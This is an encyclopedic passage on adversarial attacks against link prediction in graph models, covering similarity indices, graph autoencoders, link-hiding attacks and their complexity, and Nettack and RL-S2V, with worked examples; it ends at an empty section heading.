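# Adversarial attacks on link prediction in graph embedding models

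## How links are predicted from node embeddings, and what an attacker can change

Link prediction estimates which connections in a network are missing from the data or will form later. Social networks use it to suggest friends, online shops to suggest products, and biologists to look for undiscovered interactions between proteins. Many current methods turn each member of the network into a short vector of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the vectors of two members. An adversarial attack on such a method is a small, deliberately chosen change to the network, such as a few added or deleted friendships, that makes the model predict incorrectly for a particular pair.

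Most early research on attacks against graph models dealt with node classification, in which a model assigns a label to a single node, according to *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey that Sun, Dou and colleagues published in 2018 and later extended. Link prediction concerns a pair of nodes, so a recurring question is whether it needs its own formulation of attacks or whether attacks built for node classification are enough.

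### Graphs, friends and purchases

A graph G = (V, E) consists of a set V of nodes and a set E of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a friendship graph, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. The neighbours of a node u, written N(u), are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of u is the number of its neighbours. The adjacency matrix A represents the graph as a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry A_uv is 1 if u and v share an edge and 0 if they do not. Adding or deleting a friendship between u and v flips both A_uv and A_vu, since friendship is mutual.

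Suppose four people on a social network are connected in a line, with Ana friends with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Dan. Ana has degree 1 and Ben has degree 2. The site has to decide whether to suggest Cleo to Ana. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines link prediction as a problem in which the observed edges are only part of the true edges, and the predictor has to sort the remaining pairs into true links and false ones.

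Item recommendation is also a form of link prediction. If users and products are nodes and purchases are edges, a recommendation is a predicted edge between a user and a product. This graph has no edges between two users or between two products, so a user's neighbours are all products and a product's neighbours are all users. Some methods that work for friendships need adapting because a user and a product can never have a neighbour in common.

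The graphs can be very large. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the friend recommendation system at VK, a Russian social network, which works on a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships.

### Three ways to score a pair

The oldest approach is a similarity index, a fixed formula that compares the neighbourhoods of two nodes and needs no training. The four indices below are among the best known. The last column applies each one to Ana and Cleo, whose only shared friend is Ben.

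| Index | Score for the pair (u, v) | Ana and Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | number of nodes in both N(u) and N(v) | 1 |
| Jaccard | common neighbours divided by the number of nodes in N(u) or N(v) | 0.5 |
| Adamic–Adar | sum, over common neighbours t, of 1 / log(degree of t) | 1.44 |
| Preferential attachment | degree of u times degree of v | 2 |

Adamic–Adar gives more weight to a shared friend who has few friends, on the reasoning that such a friend is better evidence of a tie than one who has many. These formulas are still in use, and VK, for example, uses Adamic–Adar to help pick the candidates that a learned model then ranks.

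A second approach learns the embeddings from random walks. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) starts several short walks at every node, and each step goes to a neighbour picked uniformly at random, so one possible walk is Ana, Ben, Cleo, Ben. It then treats the walks as sentences and the nodes as words, and trains a language model called skip-gram, which uses one node's vector to predict the nodes that appear within a few steps of it. Two nodes that appear near the same other nodes in the walks end up with similar vectors, whether or not they share an edge.

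Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, made the walk adjustable. Suppose the walk has just gone from t to v. The next step returns to t with weight 1/p, goes to a node adjacent to t with weight 1, and goes to a node further from t with weight 1/q. A high q keeps the walk near its start and a low q sends it outward; DeepWalk's uniform walk is the case p = q = 1. In node2vec the probability of meeting node n near node u grows with the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

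Pr(n | u) = exp(f(n) · f(u)) / Σ_v exp(f(v) · f(u))

Here f(u) is the embedding of u. The denominator is slow to compute because it sums over every node in the graph, so in practice training uses negative sampling, which contrasts each observed pair with a few randomly drawn nodes.

*LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) samples edges instead of walks. It trains one set of vectors so that linked nodes have a high dot product, and another so that nodes with similar neighbours have similar vectors. It then joins each node's two vectors end to end. The second set matters for a pair such as Ana and Cleo, who share a friend but have no edge between them. According to *Network Representation Learning* (2021), Qiu and colleagues pointed out that methods of this family implicitly factorise a matrix.

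None of these methods specifies how to turn two vectors into a prediction about a pair, and the choice affects accuracy considerably. Grover and Leskovec tested several rules on a Facebook graph of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships, using a ranking measure (AUC) on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they multiplied the two vectors entry by entry, node2vec and DeepWalk both reached 0.968, against 0.888 for Jaccard, the best of the indices. Averaging the vectors lowered node2vec's score to 0.727, below even common neighbours at 0.810.

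The third approach computes the embeddings from the graph by a formula with learned weights. The graph autoencoder of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, is the standard example, and it is also the model that many attacks use. It has two layers:

Z = Ã ReLU(Ã X W₀) W₁

X is a table with one row of features per node, such as a user's profile data. Ã is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments: every node gets an edge to itself, and each entry for a pair (u, v) is divided by the square root of the product of their degrees, with the new self-edges included. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. W₀ and W₁ hold the weights that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Since Ã appears twice, a node's embedding depends on everything within two steps of it. Each row z_u of Z is the embedding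 of u, and the score of a pair is

score(u, v) = sigmoid(z_u · z_v), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which always lies between 0 and 1.

With only four friends, the prediction can be calculated by hand. Suppose there are no features, so X is the identity matrix, and that W₀ is the identity too. Let W₁ be a single column with the invented values 2 for Ana, 2 for Ben, 1 for Cleo and −2 for Dan. No entry of Ã is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and the formula reduces to two rounds of weighted sums over neighbours. The degrees with self-edges are 2, 3, 3 and 2. In the first round Ana's value becomes 2/2 + 2/√6 = 1.816, and the whole column becomes 1.816, 1.816, 0.184 and −0.592. The second round gives Ana the embedding 1.65 and Cleo the embedding 0.425. Their product is 0.70, so the link score is sigmoid(0.70) = 0.67. If the model predicts a link whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it predicts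 that Ana and Cleo are friends.

On Cora, a network of scientific papers and citations, Kipf and Welling's autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.910, against 0.831 for DeepWalk. Most of that lead came from the features, since the autoencoder scored 0.843 without them. Ma and Wang (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, found that a carefully tuned graph autoencoder matches recent, more complicated models on widely used benchmarks. The VK system is also a graph neural network, but it uses a different layer and gives each user two vectors, one as the recipient of suggestions and one as a candidate. It still scores a pair by a dot product. In a live test, it raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over the previous system.

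### Training, testing and what the numbers measure

A graph autoencoder learns by trying to reproduce the adjacency matrix. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, write the training loss as

L = −Σ [ w A_uv ln(s_uv) + (1 − A_uv) ln(1 − s_uv) ]

where s_uv is the score of the pair, and the sum runs over all pairs. The loss is large when a true edge has a score near 0 or an absent edge has a score near 1. The weight w is the number of absent entries in A divided by the number of present ones. Without it, a model could do well by predicting no edges at all, because absent pairs are far more common. In the Facebook graph above w would be about 91.

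To test a predictor, researchers hide some of the edges, train on the rest, and check whether the model ranks the hidden edges above pairs with no edge. Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the edges for the test and another 5% for tuning, and drew an equal number of absent pairs at random. Grover and Leskovec hid half of all edges while keeping the remaining graph connected. Companies can instead select edges by time, as in the Snapchat system described in *GiGL* (2025), where the positive training examples are friendships that users formed over the following days.

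Two measures summarise such a ranking. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn true link scores higher than a randomly drawn absent one. Average precision (AP) is calculated by finding, at each true link, the share of pairs ranked there or higher that are true, then averaging those shares. Suppose four test pairs, from highest to lowest score, are true, absent, true, absent. The true pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons between a true and an absent pair, so the AUC is 0.75. The AP is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Recommender systems show only a few suggestions, so they are often evaluated on just the top K places.

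These numbers are hard to compare across papers. Common neighbours scored an AUC of 0.810 on the Facebook graph in Grover and Leskovec's test and 0.993 in Chen and colleagues' test on a Facebook graph with the same number of nodes and edges. The formula is the same, so the difference must come from how each group built its test. The choice of absent pairs also affects the scores. On that graph, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.86% for the graph autoencoder and 31.37% for common neighbours, but they tested common neighbours against all unobserved pairs and the autoencoder against a small sample of them.

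AUC and AP measure a model's performance over many pairs, so an attack on one pair may leave both almost unchanged. Attack success rate is a more direct measure. It is the share of target pairs whose prediction flips within the number of changes the attacker may make. It depends on that limit and on the prediction threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.5. They therefore also report the average number of changed edges, counting each failed attack as having used the full limit.

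### What the attacker chooses

Some attackers want to change the predicted link between two specific nodes, called the target pair. They may try to hide the link by lowering its score or promote it by raising the score. Chen and colleagues define success as changing the target's prediction within a limit, called the budget, on the number of edges added and removed. Other attackers want to reduce the model's overall accuracy. The attack survey by Sun and colleagues treats this as a separate goal and considers such attacks easier to detect when the attacker tampers with training data.

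Even with a small budget, an attacker has too many options to try them all. The Facebook graph has about 8 million pairs of people, any of which the attacker could link or unlink, so there are about 33 trillion ways to make just two changes. Most of the research is therefore about finding good changes without an exhaustive search.

It is hard to say how large a budget still counts as small, because graphs have no agreed equivalent to keeping every pixel of an image close to its original value. Chen and colleagues tie the budget to the link degree of the pair, which is the number of edges that touch either node, excluding the edge between them. They argue that changes go unnoticed if they are much fewer than the link degree, yet their experiments allow as many changes as the link degree. On the Facebook graph that is about 190 edges on average, which is only 0.2% of all friendships but could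 mean replacing nearly every friend the two people have. For Ana and Cleo the link degree is 3, so the budget would cover the entire graph.

The attacker may also be limited in which edges they can change. A direct attack changes edges at one of the two target nodes, while an indirect attack changes only edges that touch neither. Chen and colleagues compare an attack that can change any edge with a single-node attack, which changes only the edges of one member of the pair. The single-node attack is closer to what an ordinary user can do, since users can add and remove friends but cannot control other people's accounts.

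An attacker can change the graph before or after the model is trained. In an evasion attack, the change comes after training and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, it comes before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Sun and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which the attacker picks an altered graph Ĝ that maximises the loss on the target, while the model's weights minimise the training loss on a graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ = Ĝ. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change to the graph also changes the weights.

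The example of the four friends shows how evasion works. Suppose someone wants to hide the link between Ana and Cleo, and deletes the friendship between Ben and Cleo. The weights stay the same, but every node now has degree 2, counting its self-edge. Ana's embedding becomes 2 and Cleo's becomes −0.5, so the score drops from 0.67 to sigmoid(−1) = 0.27, which flips the prediction. The deletion might not flip it after retraining, because W₀ and W₁ would change too.

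Whether an attack counts as evasion or poisoning can depend on the predictor. Common neighbours has no training phase, so any change to the graph affects its predictions immediately. DeepWalk stores a learned vector for each node, and a new edge has no effect until the vectors are retrained, so every attack on it through the graph is a poisoning attack. VK periodically recomputes its embeddings from the current graph and periodically retrains the model from scratch. In a system like that, a fake friendship could work as evasion once the embeddings are recomputed, and later as poisoning once the model is retrained.

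Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if an entry of the adjacency matrix changed slightly. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without access to the real model can still train their own, called a surrogate, and choose changes that work against it, hoping they also work against the real one. Changes that work against a different model are said to transfer. For example, deleting the friendship between Ben and Cleo transfers because it lowers the autoencoder's score for the target pair and also cuts the pair's common neighbours from 1 to 0. A commercial system may be harder to attack than the models in most experiments. At VK, a candidate has to pass a selection stage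 before the graph network scores it, and the dot product is only one input to a further ranking model.

The mathematics is the same whatever the attacker's motives. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants a site to recommend him to an innocent user and edits his own connections because that is less conspicuous than editing hers. They also suggest using the algorithm for privacy, since someone may want to stop a predictor from inferring a sensitive relationship. An organisation that publishes a dataset can protect such a relationship by changing any edge before release, while a private individual can change only the edges of their own account. A criminal group could use the same method to conceal its contacts.

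## Hiding links from similarity scores (2007 to 2019)

### Link prediction as a privacy attack

Early research on hiding links dealt with publishing data. A university or phone company that releases a graph for research can replace names with random numbers and delete the relationships it considers sensitive, but others may still be able to infer those relationships from the remaining edges. Zheleva and Getoor (2007), in *Preserving the Privacy of Sensitive Relationships in Graph Data*, called this problem link re-identification. They treat whoever runs the link predictor as the attacker and changes to the graph as the defence. Later papers on adversarial attacks swap these roles, so that whoever changes the graph is the attacker, although the changes may be identical.

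Their example is a graph of students. The published edges show who takes a class together and who belongs to the same research group, and the attacker wants to infer who is friends with whom. For this the attacker uses a formula called noisy-or, which treats every observed edge as an independent possible cause of friendship:

P(friends) = 1 − (1 − λ₀)(1 − λ₁) … (1 − λₙ)

Here λ₁ to λₙ are the strengths of the n observed edges between two students, and λ₀ covers causes missing from the data. Zheleva and Getoor set λ₀ to 0.2, the strength of a shared class to 0.4, and the strength of a shared research group to 0.6. Two students who share one class and one research group are therefore friends with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.81.

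An obvious defence is to delete edges at random before release. Zheleva and Getoor compared deleting half of the edges with merging students into clusters and publishing only the number of edges between clusters. They tried both on 100 artificial graphs of 100 students and counted the friendships that the attacker inferred correctly. When the attacker accepted only predictions with a probability above 0.6 or 0.8, merging protected friendships much better than random deletion. In the example above, deleting the class edge lowers the probability only to 0.68, so the pair remains exposed at the 0.6 threshold. The attacker in this test is very well informed, since the formula used to predict the friendships also generated them. The test also counts merging as harmless to the data because no edges disappear, even though researchers can no longer see which individuals are connected.

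Other researchers kept the individual nodes and randomised the edges. Milani Fard and Wang (2015), in *Neighborhood randomization for link privacy in social network analysis*, redirected links to random destinations nearby, which distorts the graph less than redirecting them anywhere. However, Ying and Wu (2009), in *On Link Privacy in Randomizing Social Networks*, found that an attacker can use similarity measures to recover sensitive links from a randomised graph. Staying off a social network may not hide a link either. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012) reports that a network's operator can predict with a high rate of success whether two non-members know each other.

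Random changes are inefficient because most of them fall on edges that have little to do with the sensitive pair. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Target Defense Against Link-Prediction-Based Attacks via Evolutionary Perturbations*, compared random changes with deliberately chosen ones. Their predictor was the resource allocation index, which resembles Adamic–Adar but weights each shared neighbour by 1 divided by its degree, rather than by 1 divided by the logarithm of its degree. To test a defence, they removed the sensitive edges from a graph, ranked all unconnected pairs, and counted how many of the removed edges appeared in the top k, where k is the number of edges removed. In a small example, a sensitive pair still has a score of 1 after its edge is removed, much higher than the other pairs. Deleting one more edge and adding another lowers the score to 0.5, which no longer stands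 out.

One of their methods is a simple rule that handles the pairs in order from highest score to lowest. For a sensitive pair, it deletes an edge to the shared neighbour with the lowest degree, or links two shared neighbours to each other so that their degrees rise and their weights fall. For a pair with no relationship, it adds an edge that raises the score, which creates a decoy. Yu and colleagues then replaced the rule with an evolutionary search, which starts from many random lists of deletions and additions, keeps those that hide the sensitive pairs best, and alters them to produce new lists. The search did better than the rule on their six networks, and its changes also transferred to other link predictors. Researchers later used similarity indices in the same way to test whether attacks on neural networks transfer. Neither the rule nor the search guarantees how close its result is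 to the best possible one.

### The best deletions for a single pair

Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, asked when an attacker can find the best changes exactly. They allowed only deletions. In their model an analyst, who might be investigating a gang, queries pairs of people and records an edge wherever a query reveals one. The attacker has a set H of target pairs to hide and can delete at most k of the observed edges E_Q:

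minimise Σ_{(u,v) ∈ H} w_uv Sim(u, v; E_a), where E_a ⊂ E_Q and |E_a| ≤ k

E_a is the set of deleted edges, Sim(u, v; E_a) is the similarity of u and v after the deletions, and w_uv is the importance of hiding that pair. The objective was formulated for pairs of nodes and doesn't use the label or any other property of a single node. Deleting an edge can mean preventing the analyst from observing it. In *Adversarial robustness of similarity-based link prediction*, Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik (2019) studied how an analyst could respond by making some queries reliable.

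The difficulty of hiding links depends on the similarity index. Local indices, such as common neighbours, Jaccard and Adamic–Adar, use only the two nodes and their immediate neighbours. Global indices use the whole graph.

For a local index and one target pair (u, v), the attacker should only cut edges between a target node and a shared neighbour. Other deletions don't lower the score and can raise it. In the line of four friends, Ana and Cleo have a Jaccard score of 0.5, because they have two friends between them, Ben and Dan, and share only Ben. If Cleo drops Dan, only Ben is left and the score rises to 1. Similarly, if a shared friend loses one of their other friends, their degree falls and their contribution to Adamic–Adar rises.

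Under Adamic–Adar, it also matters which shared neighbour the attacker cuts first, because each one contributes 1 / log(degree) to the score. Suppose u and v have three shared neighbours, with degrees 2, 5 and 20. They contribute 1.44, 0.62 and 0.33, for a total of 2.40. An attacker who can delete only one link removes 60% of the score by cutting the neighbour of degree 2, but only 14% by cutting the neighbour of degree 20. The optimal attack cuts shared neighbours in increasing order of degree, and its running time grows linearly with their number. Deleting a neighbour's link to either u or v is enough to stop it being shared, so either person can carry out the whole attack from their own account.

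Jaccard and several related indices divide the number of shared neighbours by a quantity that grows with the degrees of u and v. Deleting an edge to a shared neighbour therefore has two opposite effects on the score, because it lowers the numerator but also lowers the degree of u or v. Zhou and colleagues prove that the attacker should still use all k deletions on edges to shared neighbours, and should never delete both u's and v's edges to the same neighbour. The attacker then only has to decide how many of the k edges to delete at u and how many at v.

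The Salton index divides the number of shared neighbours by the square root of d(u) × d(v), so the effect of removing a shared friend depends on whether u or v drops them. Suppose u has 4 friends, v has 10, and they share 3, which gives a score of 0.47. If u drops a shared friend, the score becomes 2/√(3 × 10) = 0.37. If v does so instead, it becomes 2/√(4 × 9) = 0.33. Finding the best way to split the deletions between u and v takes at most on the order of k steps.

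### Why hiding many pairs is hard

Deleting one link can affect several target pairs. Suppose the target pairs are (a, b) and (b, c), and each pair's only shared neighbour is w. Cutting w–b hides both pairs, because neither then has a shared neighbour. Cutting w–a hides only (a, b), and cutting w–c hides only (b, c).

Choosing well in such cases means solving the classic vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. Any graph can be turned into such a case by making each node a person who is friends with w and shares no other friend with the rest, and making each edge a target pair. A pair is hidden once w loses contact with at least one of its members, so the attacker must cut w off from at least one person in every pair. Those people form a vertex cover of the original graph. In the small case above, that graph is the line a–b–c, and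 its smallest cover is b alone.

Vertex cover is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve every problem in the large class NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A polynomial-time method for finding the best deletions would solve vertex cover, so hiding an arbitrary set of pairs is NP-hard too. Zhou and colleagues extend the proof from common neighbours to the other local indices by adding nodes that keep the degrees positive.

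This is a worst-case result, and one natural case with many target pairs is easy. Suppose a gang wants to hide every link among its members, and all the links matter equally. Under common neighbours, an outsider who knows S members adds 1 to the score of each pair among them, or S(S − 1)/2 in total. An outsider who knows five members contributes 10, and cutting one of those edges lowers the contribution to 6. For an outsider who knows three, one cut lowers it from 3 to 1. The attacker can make the cut that lowers the total score most at each step, and the result is optimal. The same holds for Adamic–Adar and resource allocation. This works because every pair of members is a target, so it doesn't matter which member an outsider is cut off from.

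For the general case, Zhou and colleagues use the same greedy procedure as an approximation. Its guarantee depends on submodularity, which here means that a deletion reduces similarity by at most as much after other deletions as it would have at the start. Common neighbours has this property because once u's link to a shared neighbour is deleted, deleting v's link to that neighbour reduces similarity no further. For any objective of this kind, the greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction.

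Jaccard and Adamic–Adar need an extra step because their denominators change as the attacker deletes edges. Zhou and colleagues fix each denominator at the lowest value it could reach if the attacker used the entire budget to lower it. This gives an upper bound on the total similarity, and the greedy guarantee applies to the reduction in that bound, not in the similarity itself.

### Scores that depend on the whole graph

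The Katz index counts all walks between two nodes and gives longer ones less weight:

Katz(u, v) = β (A)_uv + β² (A²)_uv + β³ (A³)_uv + …

The entry (A^l)_uv is the number of walks of length l from u to v. A walk may visit the same node more than once. The sum converges if β is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A, and the scores for all pairs are then the entries of (I − βA)⁻¹ − I. Unlike the local indices that depend on shared neighbours, Katz can give a positive score to two people with no friend in common. Ana and Dan, at opposite ends of the line of four friends, have a Katz score of about 0.001 when β is 0.1.

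Commute time is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from u to v and back. A long commute time means low similarity, so an attacker who wants to hide a link tries to increase it. Commute time equals twice the number of edges in the graph multiplied by the effective resistance between u and v, which is the electrical resistance between them if every edge were a one-ohm resistor.

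The same deletion can have opposite effects on different indices. The table below shows how deleting one friendship in the line affects the scores of Ana and Cleo, with β again set to 0.1.

| Deleted friendship | Adamic–Adar | Jaccard | Katz | Commute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.5 | 0.0103 | 12 |
| Cleo–Dan | 1.44 | 1 | 0.0102 | 8 |
| Ben–Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Deleting the friendship between Cleo and Dan lowers the target pair's Katz score very slightly, because it removes the walks that detour through Dan. But it also exposes the pair by raising its Jaccard score and shortening its commute time, since a random walker can no longer lose time by visiting Dan. In general, a deletion can never raise a Katz score, but it can move commute time in either direction. Commute time is proportional to the resistance multiplied by the number of edges, and a deletion reduces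 the number of edges while raising the resistance or leaving it unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues prove that finding the best deletions for Katz or commute time is NP-hard even with a single target pair. The proof uses the fact that, among all connected graphs on the same nodes, the Katz score of u and v is lowest, and their effective resistance highest, when the graph is a single line with u at one end and v at the other. Deciding whether k deletions can bring the score down to this minimum therefore means deciding whether the graph contains a path from u to v that visits every node exactly once. This is a version of the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

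The proof requires the attacker to leave the graph connected. In the graph it constructs, u has only one edge, so cutting that edge would isolate u and reduce the Katz score to 0. Without the condition, an attacker with a large enough budget could always separate u from v, and standard algorithms quickly find the smallest set of edges that does so. The condition is reasonable in practice, since someone who drops all of their contacts is likely to attract attention, but the proof covers only attacks that meet it.

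The Katz score is hard to attack optimally, but greedy deletion gives a good approximation. Deleting an edge destroys all the walks that use it, and earlier deletions may already have destroyed some of them, so the reduction in the score is submodular. Greedy deletion therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the greatest possible reduction, for one pair or for a weighted set of pairs. This guarantee applies to the reduction, not to the score that remains. If the total score is 10 and the best deletions would lower it to 1, greedy deletion will remove at least 63% of the possible 9, or about 5.7, which could leave 4.3, more than four times the optimum.

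The same argument fails for commute time because effective resistance is not submodular. Suppose three separate routes join u and v, each two edges long, so the resistance is 2/3. Cutting one route raises it to 1, a gain of 1/3, and cutting a second raises it to 2, a gain of 1. Because a later cut can add more than an earlier one, a greedy attacker may undervalue cuts that are effective only in combination. A later cut can also add less, since cutting the other edge of a broken route has no effect.

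Zhou and colleagues instead use the approximation 1/d(u) + 1/d(v), where d is a node's degree, which is close to the effective resistance in certain large random graphs. For one pair, the best strategy under this approximation is to use the whole budget on the target node with fewer edges. The attacker can delete any of that node's edges as long as the graph remains connected, because the formula depends only on degrees.

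Zhou and colleagues hid 20 target pairs at once. For local indices, they report results for resource allocation and the Sørensen index, a close relative of Jaccard, on a Facebook graph of 786 people and 12,291 friendships and on an artificial network of 1,000 nodes. Relatively few deletions lowered the total similarity substantially, while randomly deleting edges of the target nodes worked poorly. The calculated bound on the attack's distance from optimal stayed within 20% of the original similarity. These results measure the targets' total score, but a predictor usually ranks pairs, and a pair whose score has halved may still be near the top of the list.

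### What one person can do

In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (2018), Waniek, Zhou and colleagues made the attack's objective depend on how pairs rank. A person, the evader, has relationships that do not appear in the graph, and a seeker ranks all unconnected pairs by similarity. The evader may add or remove up to b edges to minimise the AUC or average precision with which the ranking identifies the hidden relationships. A pair can therefore become better hidden without any change in its own score if enough other pairs overtake it.

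Waniek and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for nine local indices, including common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic–Adar and resource allocation. It is hard even with one hidden pair. The attack of Zhou and colleagues can run in linear time because it has a different objective and permits different changes. In the case that Waniek and colleagues construct for their proof, the evader can only add friends from a given list.

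Suppose seven other people, the rivals, have the same similarity score as the evader's hidden contact. Each candidate friend knows exactly three rivals, and befriending that candidate lifts those three above the hidden contact. If the candidates know rivals 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, then befriending the last two lifts only five rivals, because both candidates know rival 5. The evader has to lift as many rivals as possible with a limited number of new friends. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete even when every set has three members.

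Since the exact problem is hard, Waniek and colleagues propose two rules of thumb that do not require a view of the whole network. One is closed-triad removal, in which the evader unfriends people who are also friends with a hidden contact. If someone is friends with three hidden contacts, unfriending that person removes a shared friend from all three hidden pairs, so the rule starts with the person shared by the most pairs. Under the nine indices, such a deletion may leave a hidden pair's score unchanged but can never raise it.

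The other rule is open-triad creation, in which the evader befriends someone who does not know the hidden contact but has many friends whom the evader does not know. The evader now shares a friend with each of those people, so their pairs with the evader rise in the ranking. Under indices such as Jaccard, the new friend also raises the evader's degree, which lowers the hidden pair's score.

Closed-triad removal is simple because it counts only the hidden pairs that a deletion affects and ignores the degrees of the shared friends. With one hidden pair, all shared friends therefore count equally, so in the Adamic–Adar example above, the rule might leave a score of 0.96 or 2.06, depending on how it breaks the tie. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of this type as a baseline. Its performance varied across local indices, and their own methods for Katz and commute time did significantly better. However,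 those methods need more information or computation. The Katz attack requires the whole observed graph, while a Facebook user can see which friends they have in common with someone.

*How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the journal version, contains the most realistic test. It uses a network of 829,725 phone connections between 248,763 customers of a European telecom operator. For each similarity index, the researchers randomly picked ten people with at least nine contacts and let each make five changes to hide three relationships. Removing edges was far more effective than adding them, which had a negligible effect. Alternating between the two was no better.

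The size of the network probably explains much of this difference. It contains about 31 billion pairs, so a new friendship that raises the scores of even a thousand pairs barely changes the hidden pair's rank. Adding friends worked in much smaller networks, though removing them still worked better. Removing friends is also a personal sacrifice, since someone with nine contacts would lose more than half of them in five deletions.

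Waniek and colleagues also compared their rules with random changes to the same person's connections. The rules worked better for every index, and random changes often left the hidden relationships more exposed than before. This fits the Jaccard example, in which Cleo makes the link with Ana more visible by dropping the wrong friend.

In artificial networks, links were harder to hide when the network was larger and easier to hide when people had more connections on average. A likely reason is that most pairs in a large, sparse network have no shared friend, so a hidden pair that still has even one ranks above nearly all of them. Real social networks are very large and sparse, so links in them are hard to hide.

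Both rules assume that the evader has information that may not be available. Closed-triad removal requires a list of the hidden contact's friends. This is easy to get if both people want to conceal the relationship, but may not be if only one does. Unfriending someone also does not help if the seeker has kept an older copy of the network, and the sudden disappearance of several shared friends could itself look suspicious. Waniek and colleagues therefore suggest that the evader may have to avoid creating the revealing connections, for example by not making the phone calls.

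## How attacking a pair differs from attacking a node (2018)

Attacks on similarity scores targeted pairs of nodes from the start, but the first attacks on graph neural networks targeted single nodes. In a common test problem, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and a model predicts each paper's subject from its words, its citations and the known subjects of a few other papers. The standard model for this is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. It has the same two layers as Kipf and Welling's graph autoencoder and differs only in the last step. The autoencoder compares two embeddings to score a pair, while the GCN turns each node's output into a probability for each class.

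### Nettack

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which makes a GCN misclassify one chosen node. The attacker can add or remove edges and alter features, such as the words recorded for a paper, within a total budget of changes. These changes can be made to the target node directly or to other nodes, which the paper calls influencers.

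Nettack tries to maximise the margin by which the best wrong class beats the right one:

max_{c ≠ y} ln p(c) − ln p(y)

Here y is the target's original class and p(c) is the probability the model assigns to class c. The model misclassifies the target when the margin is above zero. Zügner and colleagues treat this as a poisoning problem, so the probabilities should come from a model trained on the altered graph.

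Retraining the GCN for every possible change would take far too long, so Nettack uses a simpler surrogate. It drops the ReLU step, so the two weight matrices merge into one and the output becomes Ã²XW. The last step of the GCN divides all the class scores by the same total, which cancels out of the margin. The surrogate's margin therefore depends on the graph only through the target's row of Ã², which is zero for every node more than two steps away. After an edge flip, Nettack can update each entry of the row in constant time. It calculates exactly how much each permitted flip would change the surrogate's margin, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. The real GCN trains on the altered graph only after these flips are made.

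Gradients are an unreliable shortcut for ranking edge flips, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and an edge is either present or absent. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual changes in the loss, the two often differed, sometimes even in direction.

They also wanted the altered graph to look normal. Nettack uses a strict statistical test to rule out any flip that would noticeably shift the distribution of degrees. It adds a word to a paper only if that word tends to occur alongside the words already there.

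In the main test, the number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. On Cora, the citation network, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the direct attack and 1% after it, even with retraining. Linking the target to random nodes of other classes left 61% correct, and an indirect attack through five of the target's neighbours left 67%. The direct attack also transferred to DeepWalk, where accuracy fell from 82% to 2%.

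### Learning an attack by trial and error

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, gave the attacker much less information. Their main method, RL-S2V, needs only the model's predicted class, not its weights or probabilities. The model stays fixed, so this is an evasion attack.

RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Each action adds or deletes an edge. Once the program has made all the changes it is allowed, the reward is 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. The program learns a Q-function, which estimates the final reward from each possible action.

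A graph with N nodes has about N²/2 possible edge changes. To avoid scoring them all, RL-S2V picks one end of the edge and then the other, which takes about 2N evaluations. The target is still a single node, even though the attack picks two nodes to define the edge. A graph neural network computes the Q-values from the target's surroundings, so the trained attack can be applied to targets that were not used in training.

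Dai and colleagues require that an attack change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. In their node experiments, they tried to ensure this by letting the attacker delete only one edge, within two steps of the target. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 70.7%, so RL-S2V found nearly all the deletions that worked. On 500 other papers, without querying the model about them, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while random deletions lowered it to 78.4%.

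These attacks look far weaker than Nettack, but Nettack could make more changes, including additions. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that a later method, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V, and that ReWatt's developers attributed this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

### Ranking edges by gradient

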